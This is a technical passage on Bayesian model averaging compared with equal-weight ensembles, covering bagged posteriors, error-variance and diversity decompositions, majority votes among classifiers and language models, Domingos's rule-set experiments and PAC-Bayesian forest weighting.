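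Small differences between two models' fitted values can make the odds between them swing widely by chance. With 1,000 observations and fitted values that typically differ by a fifth of the noise standard deviation, the log odds have a variance of 1,000 × 0.04, or 40. Their standard deviation is then 6.3, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by about 550. If the real noise has a standard deviation 1.5 times what the models assume, the standard deviation of the log odds rises to 9.5, and a change of that size multiplies the odds by about 13,000.

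The formula does not directly include how wrong each model is, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. Regressions that share most of their predictors should be less prone to the problem, since the flexibility they share cancels out. The versions of the Smets–Wouters model look like an exception, because each is the base version with some parameters fixed. Oelrich and colleagues extended the formula to several outcomes and found that the variance can be large even if the models disagree about only one combination of the outcomes, when they understate that combination's variability.

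This makes it difficult to choose which models to include. David Draper advised analysts to include widely different models that "stake out the corners in the model space", so that the list represents the real uncertainty. But Oelrich and colleagues point out that posterior weights are most likely to be overconfident when the list contains only a few, widely different models.

### Refitting on resampled data

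An analyst usually has one data set and cannot draw another to see whether the winner changes. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, imitate new data sets by resampling the one available, as bagging does for classifiers:

1. Draw $M$ observations with replacement from the $N$ in the data set.
2. Compute the posterior weight of every model, treating the resample as the data.
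3. Repeat about 100 times and note which model wins each time.
4. Average each model's weight over the resamples.

The last step produces the bagged posterior. Before starting, it is worth computing the weights twice on the original data with different random seeds. Many marginal likelihoods are estimated by simulation, and Reichelt and colleagues note that the error in these estimates is a separate source of instability.

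In the two-normal example with 100 observations, suppose the log ratio is 60, a typical value. Resampling adds variation with a standard deviation of about 89, so the favoured model has the larger weight in about 75 percent of resamples of size 100. The ordinary weights differ by a factor of 10²⁶, but the bagged weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. A forecast with the bagged weights loses at most 0.14 nats per observation relative to the true distribution, compared with 3.4 for the favoured model alone.

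The resample size $M$ matters. For two equally good models and $M = N$, Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged weight is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 in large samples. One of the models will therefore get a weight above 0.95 in a tenth of data sets, so a 95 percent win rate in the resamples is weaker evidence than it looks. If $M$ grows more slowly than $N$ but faster than $\sqrt N$, the bagged weight converges to one half. They recommend $M = N^{0.95}$ by default and $N^{0.75}$ when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. For 10,000 observations, these are about 6,300 and 1,000. Smaller resamples also need more repetitions to cover the data. With $M = 1{,}000$ here, about 120 resamples are needed to be 95 percent sure that every observation appears at least once.

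The recommended test for whether the models are clearly wrong uses a model broad enough to be correct if any model on the list is, such as the regression with all the predictors. If that model is correct, bagging with $M = N$ should double the posterior variance of its parameters. The mismatch index is 1 minus twice the ordinary variance divided by the bagged variance, so it is near 0 for a correct model and rises as the ordinary posterior becomes overconfident. The suggested cutoff for using the smaller resamples is 0.3.

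Huggins and Miller tested the bagged posterior on simulated regressions with 10 candidate predictors and a true relationship that none of the models could express. Two pairs of predictors were equally good approximations. In large samples, the ordinary posterior put nearly all its weight on one pair or the other, depending on the data set. The bagged posterior spread its weight and was much more stable with smaller resamples, although it put some weight on slightly worse predictors. When the correct model was on the list, the two posteriors were similar if the resample size $M$ was at least $N^{0.95}$, though the bagged weights were a little further from 0 and 1.

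On real data, the mismatch index was 1.00 for 20,650 California housing records, 0.62 for Boston housing and 0.03 for a diabetes data set. When each data set was split into parts, the bagged probabilities for the predictors generally varied less between parts than the unbagged ones and stayed closer to the result from the full data.

They also returned to evolutionary trees, with DNA from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus. They ran five models of sequence evolution and measured the overlap between the sets of trees holding 99 percent of each model's posterior probability. With ordinary weights, the simplest model had no overlap with three of the others and 0.2 percent with the fourth. With bagged weights, every pair overlapped, typically by 30 to 50 percent. Spreading the weight over a huge number of trees would also create overlap, so they compared the bagged results with the ordinary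 posterior of the most flexible DNA model. That posterior favoured two trees, and four of the five bagged posteriors gave those two substantial probability.

These tests measured agreement between analyses, and none of them scored forecasts of new data. The method also needs about 100 refits, is slower to favour a model that really is better, and has theory that covers only independent observations.

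A simpler remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less influence. For models without free parameters, this multiplies the log ratio by the power. In the two-normal example, a power of 0.1 would turn a log ratio of 60 into 6, which still gives an arbitrary winner odds of 400 to 1.

### Recent alternatives to refitting

In *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026) avoid the refits by fitting each model once and recording the negative log probability it gives to each observation. A model's average over these values estimates its KL divergence from the truth plus a constant that is the same for all models, so the differences between models have ordinary margins of error. With 100 observations in the two-normal example, the favourite would typically be ahead by 0.6 nats per observation with a standard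 error of 0.9, which is not decisive.

The method can also find the simplest model within a chosen distance of the best. Choi and colleagues applied it to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies, which they modelled as a mixture of normal distributions. The ordinary posterior favoured more components as the sample grew, reaching between 10 and 25 at 4,000 galaxies. They found that more than 8 were needed only to keep more than 99 percent of the achievable improvement over a flat distribution. A version that only identifies the closest model has the same weakness as bagging with $M = N$, since two tied models divide the weight at random. They replaced it with a smoother score that gives both tied models a high value.

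*Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) addresses understated variability in regression. The analyst specifies only how the mean and variance of the outcome depend on the predictors, not its full distribution. If the mean and variance are specified correctly, the model probabilities behave in large samples as they would under a correct likelihood. *Variational bagging* (2025) applies bagging to the posterior of a model's parameters, where resamples as large as the original dataset already give cautious intervals.

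A model that is favoured consistently across resamples can still forecast badly. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) examines a normal model with variance 1 and an unknown mean, fitted to data from various other distributions. If the data come from the two-normal mixture, Berk's result implies that the ordinary posterior settles on a mean of 0, midway between the two humps, where few observations fall. Refitting on resamples would give nearly the same mean every time, but the forecast would score 1.37 nats per observation below an equal-weight average of the model at −2 and the model at 2. The paper's method chooses the spread of the posterior to improve the combined forecast, so uncertainty about the mean need not vanish when the model is wrong.

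## What an equal-weight average gains: lower variance

When the posterior weight concentrates on one model, BMA's forecast has the same error as that model. An equal-weight average usually has a smaller error because the models' errors partly cancel. The gain depends on how many models are averaged and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### The variance of a weighted average

Suppose $K$ models forecast the same quantity, and let $e_k$ be model $k$'s error, its forecast minus the true value. Each error averages zero over the data sets the analyst might have collected, so the models are unbiased. Every error has variance $v$, and every pair has correlation $r$. For fixed weights $w_k$ that sum to one, the variance of the combined error is

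$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k w_k e_k\Big) = v\sum_k w_k^2 + r v \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k .$$

Because the weights sum to one, the last sum equals $1 - \sum_k w_k^2$. With $m = 1/\sum_k w_k^2$, the effective number of models, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var} = v\left[\,r + \frac{1-r}{m}\,\right].$$

No choice of weights removes the part $rv$, which comes from error the models share. The rest shrinks as the weights spread out. With ten models and a correlation of 0.3, the error variance is 0.37$v$ under equal weights and $v$ when one model has all the weight. The posterior weights of the ten classifiers in the earlier table had an effective number of 6.3 after 10 examples and 1.12 after 100. Ten regressions with those weights would have error variances of 0.41$v$ and 0.92$v$, so most of the benefit of averaging would be gone by 100 examples.

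In practice $r$ is rarely near zero. If the outcome contains unpredictable noise, every model's error includes that same noise, which raises $r$ even for models that have nothing else in common.

### How much worse the other models can be

Equal weights also give a share to models that deserve less. Suppose two unbiased models have error variances $v$ and $cv$, where $c$ is greater than 1. Their plain mean has variance $v(1 + c + 2r\sqrt{c})/4$, so it beats the better model as long as

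$$c + 2r\sqrt{c} < 3 .$$

If two models' errors are uncorrelated, their equal-weight average has a lower error variance than the better model alone as long as the worse model's variance is less than 3 times the better model's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 1.7 times. The same calculation works for ten models when one is the best and the other nine have the same, higher variance.

| Correlation | Limit on $c$, two models | Limit on $c$, ten models |
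|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

An equal-weight average of ten independent models can tolerate quite poor members, but correlation $r$ between the models removes most of that tolerance. The limit on how poor the members can be stays below $1/r$ even if the analyst adds more models.

An equal-weight average can beat its best single model and still include a model that makes it worse. The average of nine independent models, each with variance $v$, has variance 0.11$v$. Adding a tenth independent model with variance $5v$ raises this to 0.14$v$, which is still far lower than the variance of any single model. The tenth model lowers the variance of the average only if its own variance is below about 2.1$v$.

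Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018) solved the two-model case for any weights and biases in the supporting information to *Model averaging in ecology*. If both models are unbiased, a weighted average can beat the better one only if the correlation between their forecasts is less than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For example, if the worse model's standard deviation is twice the better model's and the correlation is 0.5 or more, the worse model's best weight is zero. Dormann and colleagues expect forecasts from real models to be highly correlated, which limits what averaging can achieve. The best weights are also unknown in practice, and estimating them adds error.

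An analyst who cannot tell the models apart in advance has a stronger reason to average. Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that adding a member never raises the expected loss of an equal-weight average if the members are interchangeable beforehand and the loss is convex, as squared error and the negative log score are. A fixed list of models meets the first condition if the analyst adds them in random order. The guarantee holds on average over the possible orders, so a particular addition can still raise the loss.

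### Average error minus disagreement

The variance formula describes what happens over many data sets. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds for every single forecast. If model $k$ forecasts $f_k$, the weighted average is $\bar f$ and the outcome is $y$, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \sum_k w_k (f_k - y)^2 - \sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2 .$$

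The first term on the right is the members' average squared error. The second is their disagreement, or spread around the combined forecast. The identity follows from writing $f_k - y$ as $(f_k - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$, squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term vanishes because the weighted deviations from $\bar f$ sum to zero.

Suppose three models forecast 6, 12 and 15, and the outcome is 10. The model that forecast 12 is the most accurate.

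| Weights | Average member error | Disagreement | Error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 on the best model, 0.05 on each other | 5.65 | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| All on the best model | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Putting all the weight on the best model cuts the weighted average of the models' squared errors from 15 to 4, but it also removes all the disagreement, and the combined forecast gets worse. Equal weighting does better here because the models err on both sides of the outcome. If they had forecast 12, 13 and 14, all on the same side of the outcome, the disagreement under equal weights would be only 0.67, and the mean's squared error of 9 would be more than twice the best model's 4.

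Disagreement is never negative, so the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. The identity does not guarantee that the average does as well as the best member. The log score has a similar property, because the logarithm of an average probability is at least the average of the logarithms.

We can measure how much models disagree without knowing any outcomes. Training them on different subsets of the data can increase disagreement, but leaves each model with less data. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks to fit a square wave from 200 examples and held out a different 40 from each network. The average of the five was as accurate as when every network trained on all 200. In some of their other experiments, holding out data made the average better or worse.

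*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to an average over possible training sets. The expected error is then the noise plus the members' average bias and average variance, minus a diversity term that measures their disagreement. In an experiment with bagged regression trees on California housing prices, adding trees left the average bias and variance unchanged, so the whole improvement came from diversity.

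More disagreement among models doesn't always improve their average, however. Wood and colleagues also bagged small neural networks with 20 hidden units, and larger ones with 100, to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed much more, but the average of the larger ones predicted better because the larger networks were individually better. Wood and colleagues conclude that an analyst has to trade diversity off against bias and variance.

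### Majority votes

Votes need a separate calculation, because a vote is either right or wrong. If three classifiers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. Five such classifiers reach 94.2 percent and nine reach 98.0 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. It requires members who are right more than half the time. Three independent classifiers with 40 percent accuracy reach 35.2 percent by majority.

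As the weights concentrate, voting loses its benefit sooner than averaging numerical predictions does. A classifier with more than half the weight decides every vote. In the earlier example of ten classifiers, the best one passes half the weight after about 25 examples, when the effective number of models is still about 3.

Correlated errors can make a vote better or worse, depending on how they overlap. In each row below, each of three classifiers is right 80 percent of the time.

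| Where the errors fall | Correlation between two classifiers' errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same example | −0.25 | 100% |
| Independently | 0 | 89.6% |
| All three on 10% of examples, exactly one on 30% | 0.375 | 90% |
| Exactly two on 30% of examples | 0.375 | 70% |
| Always all three together | 1 | 80% |

The members in the third and fourth rows have the same accuracies and pairwise correlation, but the vote's accuracy differs by 20 percentage points. In the fourth row, the vote is worse than any member. The vote's error rate cannot be more than twice the average member's, because at least half of the members are wrong whenever the vote is wrong.

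In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) found a mild condition, which they call competence, that rules out such harm. Roughly, for any minority share of the models, examples on which only that share is wrong must be at least as common as examples on which only that share is right. The fourth row fails this condition because two of the three models are often wrong together, while there are no examples on which just one is wrong. They tested several kinds of classifier on held-out data, and the condition held for all of them. A competent ensemble's vote is always at least as accurate as its members are on average.

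The size of the gain depends on the disagreement–error ratio, which is the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree divided by their average error rate. Theisen and colleagues proved that in a two-class problem the relative reduction in error lies between this ratio minus 1 and the ratio itself. For the three independent classifiers, the ratio is 1.07 (counting draws of the same member twice) and the error falls by 48 percent, from 20 percent to 10.4 percent. The bounds are wide, but in six of eight experimental settings the ratio and the gain had a correlation of at least 0.96.

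*How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the error of a vote among many classifiers after training only three, so an analyst can judge whether a large ensemble is worth training. The method's predictions were quite accurate on image classifiers. That setting suits the method because the networks were trained in the same way and differed only by chance.

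### Learners that gain from averaging

According to the formula, averaging helps most when learners have a large variance and their errors differ between copies. Decision trees meet both conditions, since a few changed examples can alter an early split and everything below it. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) compared single trees and single nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, with bagged versions of each. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over 100 random splits into training and test data.

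| Data set | Single tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Heart | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 7.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Nearest-neighbour classifiers gain nothing from resampling, because the nearest neighbour of a test case is present in most resamples and its label wins the vote. On the waveform data, the error fell to 21.8 percent with 10 trees, 19.4 percent with 25 and 19.3 percent with 100. The variance formula predicts this quick levelling-off when the members are correlated.

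Breiman also explained why voting can turn a mediocre classifier into a nearly optimal one. Suppose cases of a certain kind belong to class 1 with probability 0.9, and a learner predicts class 1 for them in 60 percent of its training runs. A single run is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote over many runs almost always predicts class 1, so it is right with probability about 0.9, the best possible. But if the learner predicted class 1 in only 40 percent of runs, voting would lower the probability of being right from 0.42 to about 0.10.

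Bagging can slightly worsen the predictions of stable methods. In simulated regressions with 30 candidate predictors and 60 observations, Breiman found that bagging improved models that used a few selected predictors when many predictors had small effects. It worsened models that used nearly all the predictors, because these were already stable and the resamples only approximate new data.

Very flexible models also tend to gain less from averaging. Theisen and colleagues found that the disagreement–error ratio was largest when the models were just flexible enough to fit every training example, and for neural networks it fell below 1 beyond that point. Random forests, which vote over randomised decision trees, kept their gain because a tree stops growing once it fits all its examples. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024)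 studies a simple relative of neural networks with randomly chosen features. It proves that when each model has more features than there are data points, an average of such models is nearly the same as one larger model with the same total number of parameters.

### Errors that all the members share

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share. If each model's forecast is too high by $b$ on average, the mean squared error of the equal-weight average is $b^2 + v[r + (1-r)/m]$, and only the second term depends on the weights. Two independent models with variance 1 and a bias of +1 each have a mean squared error of 2, and their equal-weight average has 1.5. If one bias were −1, the biases would cancel and the average would have a mean squared error of 0.5. This cancellation is also why the equal-weight average did so well in the earlier two-normal example.

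Bagging copies of a single learner can't cancel bias in that way, because all the copies have the same bias. Different kinds of model are more likely to have opposite biases. In *Using Iterated Bagging to Debias Regressions*, Breiman later described bagging as leaving bias relatively unchanged and proposed a version that also reduces bias, by altering the output values after the first round and bagging again.

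A vote among language models gains little when the models tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from each of three data sets that test inference from text, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the first data set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the variance formula, an equal-weight average of the nine then has variance 0.46$v$, the same as an average of about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The equal vote scored 72.0 percent against 71.8 for the best judge on the first data set, 77.7 against 84.2 on the second, and 88.7 against 91.2 on the third. Choosing the best judge on the same items slightly overstates its accuracy, but that would hardly explain the 6.5-point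 gap on the second data set.

Models that make the same mistakes are especially harmful to a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

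Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 language models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, so no vote could be right on those, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations alone predicted about 2 percent. The observed figure is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, but the earlier table of three classifiers shows why pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. Chen found that combining models rarely beat using the best one, and that the gains came from models that failed on different questions.

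The choice of members can therefore matter as much as their number. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions. On that benchmark, the diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100, because more votes ended without a majority.

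### A good model among bad ones

Equal weights predict most clearly worse than BMA when one model is right and there are plenty of data. Suppose the true mean of some measurements is 0.1 and their standard deviation is 1. One model fixes the mean at zero, and the other estimates it from $n$ measurements. The estimate has a mean squared error of $1/n$. The equal-weight average of the two forecasts has an error of $0.0025 + 1/(4n)$, because it keeps half of the first model's bias however many measurements there are. The average is more accurate than the estimate with fewer than 300 measurements and less accurate with more. With 10,000 measurements, its error is about 25 times that of the estimate, and BMA gives nearly all its weight to the model that estimates the mean.

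The loss in log score from using an equal-weight average is also limited. An average of $K$ models gives each outcome at least $1/K$ of the probability that the best model gave it, so its log score can be at most $\log K$ worse than that model's on each observation. For ten models, this limit is 2.3 nats per observation, whereas BMA's limit, given earlier, is 2.3 nats for the whole series.

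## Experiments on classifiers: posterior weights against equal votes

Between 1997 and 2000, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos compared posterior weights with simpler votes for combining the same classifiers. The simpler votes usually predicted better, as the variance formula would suggest. His method of computing the weights was flawed, but in later experiments on random forests without that flaw, posterior weights still gave no general gain over equal votes.

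### Reweighting bagged rule sets

In *Why Does Bagging Work?* Domingos tested the idea that bagging beats a single tree because it comes closer to the BMA sum. He used the decision-tree program C4.5, with an extra step that turns each tree into if–then rules. He trained it on 25 resampled versions of the training data from each of 26 public databases and estimated the error by ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data after training on the other nine.

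He then tested four versions that replaced the equal votes with posterior weights. Two computed the likelihood with the label-noise formula. The other two gave each example a probability equal to its class's share of the training examples in the same region of the model. Under each formula, a rule set either cast its whole weight for one class or split it in proportion to its class probabilities. All four versions had a higher average error than equal votes and did worse on a large majority of the databases (19 of 26, for example). The best version, which used the label-noise formula and whole votes, gave similar results with 10, 50 and 100 resamples.

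Equal voting could still be a form of Bayesian model averaging if bagging implied a prior that cancelled the likelihood. Such a prior would have to rise exponentially with training error. There is some reason to favour higher training error, because a rule set that fits the training data very closely may have fitted its noise. Domingos therefore compared each rule set's error on the examples in its resample with its error on the examples left out. The correlation was positive in all but four databases, and above 0.5 in half of the databases where it was positive. Rule sets with lower training error were usually better on new data too, so a prior favouring high training error should have made the vote worse.

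The test has a weakness, because resampling already produces high-posterior rule sets more often than poor ones. If it did so exactly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, the equal vote would already approximate BMA, as with Buntine's random trees, and weighting the votes again would count the evidence twice. Resampling is not an exact way to sample from a posterior, so this doesn't make bagging a form of BMA, but it does make bad results from reweighting weaker evidence against the idea than they appear.

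Domingos instead preferred the explanation that C4.5 favours simple models too strongly and that voting corrects this by producing a more complex one. To test this, he generated a large number of random examples, labelled them with the bagged vote and had C4.5 learn a single rule set from them. In 18 of the 22 databases where bagging helped, this rule set had a lower error than the one C4.5 learned directly. On average it achieved about 60 percent of bagging's error reduction, and it was typically two to six times as complex as the directly learned set. But a rule set that imitates the vote also keeps much of the vote's stability, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from variance reduction.

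### Four tasks where most models had no influence

In *Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction*, Domingos applied BMA to four tasks. BMA was less accurate than ad hoc methods at combining rule sets learned from different subsets of the data, and at combining the several rules that apply to one test case. In the other two tasks, learning trading rules for foreign exchange and learning concepts defined by a conjunction of conditions, he averaged over every possible rule. BMA typically gave the same result there as the single rule that fitted best, although the data were very noisy and the samples small to medium-sized.

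In all four tasks the weights were very uneven, even when the models' accuracies differed little. Most models, often all but one, had no effect on the outcome. Domingos concluded that multiple-model methods succeed mainly by reducing variance, which BMA does less because it effectively averages fewer models.

Domingos's doctoral thesis, *A Unified Approach to Concept Learning* (1997), describes one such comparison. His rule learner, RISE, was slow on large databases, so he split the training data into partitions of about 100 examples and learned a rule set from each. He tried merging the rule sets, combining them by BMA, and taking a vote in which each partition's weight was the estimated accuracy of the rule it applied to the new case. The vote consistently did best. In a two-class problem, if every rule is right at least half the time, the weights lie between one half and one, so no partition's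 vote counts more than twice as much as another's.

The thesis computes each rule set's likelihood on a different partition, so its BMA weights compare probabilities of different data. An appendix mentions this only as a matter of notation, but it is a defect, because Bayes' rule allows the analyst to ignore the overall probability of the data only if it is the same for every model. Suppose every rule set gets 80 percent of its 100 examples right on average and the noise rate is 0.2. The difference in correct answers between two partitions then has a standard deviation of 5.7. Under the label-noise formula, each additional correct answer multiplies a rule set's weight by 4, so a difference of that size gives one rule set about 2,500 times the weight of the other, only because its partition was easier.

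### Accuracies on 26 databases

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, compared BMA with bagging and partitioning as ways to combine rule sets. BMA's error rates were consistently higher than those of both. Monteith and colleagues reproduced the accuracies for a single model, bagging and BMA in the slides for their 2011 paper. The averages and the counts from the 26 individual results are:

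| | Single model | Bagging | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.89% | 78.68% | 76.55% |
| Databases where it beat the single model | | 19 | 11 |
| Databases where it lost to the single model | | 6 | 15 |

Bagging beat BMA on 19 databases, lost on 5 and tied on 2. If the methods were equally likely to win each untied comparison, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7 percent of the time. BMA's 11–15 record against the single model could easily be due to chance. The table is therefore good evidence that BMA did worse than bagging and no better than a single model, but weak evidence that it did worse than a single model.

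In four of the five databases where BMA beat bagging, bagging had also lost to the single model, and BMA did better by staying closer to the single model. Some of these gaps mean little. The largest, 55.8 against 45.0 percent, is for a lung cancer database with 32 patients, so each patient accounts for about 3 percentage points. In Monteith and colleagues' own rerun on a larger collection, discussed in the next section, BMA again came last.

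Domingos blamed BMA's results on a marked tendency to overfit, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur. Although people had recommended averaging as a cure for overfitting, exponential weights turn small accidents into large differences in weight. For example, if 25 classifiers are equally good and any two differ in correctness on 10 percent of 500 examples, the top scorer will lead the runner-up by about 2.2 correct answers on average, by luck alone. At a noise rate of 0.2, a lead of that size gives it 21 times the runner-up's weight.

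Domingos's later overview, *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, called BMA "seldom worth the trouble". That is a fair reading of these results for votes among rule sets, but the experiments don't test BMA with weights from a proper marginal likelihood.

### Training accuracy instead of a marginal likelihood

Domingos's weights lacked the penalty that a marginal likelihood puts on extra parameters. He gave each model the same prior probability and scored it on data used to build it. In the versions based on class shares, he also estimated the class probabilities from the examples he then scored.

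In a small case, 16 of 20 training examples belong to class 1, and the attributes carry no information about the class. One tree puts all 20 in a single leaf, and another gives each example its own leaf. Using the class shares in each leaf as probabilities gives the first tree a likelihood of $0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4}$ and the second a likelihood of 1. A marginal likelihood instead treats the class 1 probability in each leaf as unknown, like the coin's bias in the earlier example.

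| | One leaf | Twenty leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from class shares | 0.000045 | 1 |
| Marginal likelihood | 0.0000098 | 0.00000095 |
| Accuracy on new cases | 80% | 68% |

The class shares favour the tree that memorised the data by about 22,000 to 1, while the marginal likelihood, which integrates over the leaf probabilities, favours the single leaf by about 10 to 1. Buntine's earlier experiments, in which BMA predicted best, used the marginal likelihood. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two sets of results, although the experiments also differed in the trees they averaged and the methods they compared.

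The criticism of the label-noise version is slightly different. If the analyst fixes a classifier before seeing the data and knows the noise rate, the formula gives the exact probability of the labels. But C4.5 built the rule sets from the same data used to score them. A full Bayesian analysis would spread the prior over all the rule sets C4.5 could have produced. There are far more large rule sets than small ones, so each large one would usually have a much lower prior probability. Equal priors on the 25 rule sets that C4.5 did produce don't lower the probability of the large ones in this way.

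However, the objection does not explain everything. For the trading rules and conjunctive concepts, Domingos summed over all possible rules, so no search had picked the candidates, yet one rule still typically decided the forecast. In the earlier example of classifiers with 95 and 94 correct answers, the ratio would still be 17 if neither classifier had been trained on the 100 examples. Scoring models on their own training data can put the weight on the wrong model, but the weight concentrates even without that mistake.

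### A victory for model averaging without posterior weights

Davidson and Fan (2006), in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, appear to contradict Domingos. They argued that averaging should do better when there is substantial uncertainty about which model is best, as happens with wrong labels, many classes or few examples relative to the number of attributes. They tested two methods against bagging and boosting. Boosting trains classifiers in sequence, with each one concentrating on the examples its predecessors got wrong.

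The first method, random decision trees, chooses the attribute for each split at random instead of looking for the most informative one. It uses the training data only to set the class shares in the leaves. The second method, parametric bootstrap averaging, fits a simple probability model to the data, with attributes independent within each class. It then generates artificial data sets from that model and grows a C4.5-style tree on each. Both methods average the trees' class probabilities. Each used 30 trees, while bagging and boosting used 100. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the data sets in each row.

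| Condition | Single tree | Bagging | Boosting | Random trees | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong training labels, 5 data sets | 24.3 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| Biased training samples, 5 data sets | 14.0 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Newsgroup posts, later posts as test, 6 pairs | 14.5 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 9.3 |

The biased samples came from sorting the training data by its attributes and deleting the first tenth. The newsgroup test had a natural bias because the topics people discussed changed over the year. On four data sets with 6 to 19 classes, both averaging methods also beat bagging and boosting, except on the glass data, where random trees did not.

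Neither method computes a posterior weight for any tree. Random decision trees are drawn from a distribution that ignores the class labels, and each tree's probabilities count equally. Davidson and Fan described the bootstrap method as a frequentist counterpart of Bayesian averaging with no prior over models. The published version calls both methods approximations because they do not average over all models. The results therefore support using diverse trees with equal weights, but provide little evidence about BMA.

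Davidson and Fan's comparison with bagging also changed more than one thing at a time. Weka, the software they used, combines bagged trees by averaging their class probabilities, but they altered it to count votes. Some of their methods' advantage may therefore come from averaging probabilities rather than counting votes, but they did not test this separately. Like Domingos, though, they expected BMA to do no better than a single tree when training examples are plentiful.

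### Weights from examples the trees have not seen

Random forests allow a cleaner test, because each tree trains on a resample that leaves out about 37 percent of the examples. The tree's error on those examples is a fair estimate of its error on new data. In *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests*, Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin (2018) used these errors to choose the trees' weights.

Their method comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which gives upper limits on a weighted vote's error that hold with high probability. Despite the name, the theory doesn't assume that any model on the list generated the data. The analyst starts with reference weights $\pi$, here equal, and may then choose any weights $\rho$ after seeing the data. If $\hat L(h)$ is tree $h$'s error rate on $n$ unseen examples, the simplest limit is smallest when $\rho$ minimises

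$$\lambda n \sum_h \rho(h)\,\hat L(h) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho, \pi),$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 2. The first term favours accurate trees, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the reference weights. The solution is

$$\rho(h) \propto \pi(h)\, \exp\!\big(-\lambda n \hat L(h)\big).$$

Each mistake multiplies a tree's weight by $\exp(-\lambda)$. In the label-noise formula, each mistake multiplies it by $e/(1-e)$, where $e$ is the noise rate. The two factors are equal when $\lambda = \ln((1-e)/e)$, which is 1.39 for a noise rate of 0.2.

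The penalty does little to keep the weights even. Putting all the weight on one of 100 trees raises the penalty by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. With $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 examples, a tree whose error is one percentage point below average reduces the first term by 10. The total is therefore lower for that tree alone than for an equal vote.

Most of the weight did fall on a few trees in the experiments. On every data set except Tic-Tac-Toe, the weighted forest's test error was equal to the equal-weight forest's or slightly higher. Lorenzen and colleagues explained that the limit does not account for how the trees interact. The weights came from unseen examples, so the training-accuracy objection does not apply. The losses were small, though, so the objection may still explain some of the larger gap in Domingos's table, which came from a different learner and different data.

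They also minimised a second limit that does account for the trees' joint errors. Doing so did not concentrate the weight, partly because the trees were individually strong and partly because the method restricted how far the weights could move from equality.

Votes with exponential weights can be stable. In *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004) studied a vote that gives a classifier with training error $\hat\varepsilon$ the weight $\exp(-\eta\hat\varepsilon)$ and abstains when the two sides are nearly balanced. They proved that its output depends much less on the particular training sample than that of the classifier with the lowest training error. For a finite set of classifiers and a suitable $\eta$, an idealised vote that uses true errors instead of training errors has at most about twice the error of the best classifier.

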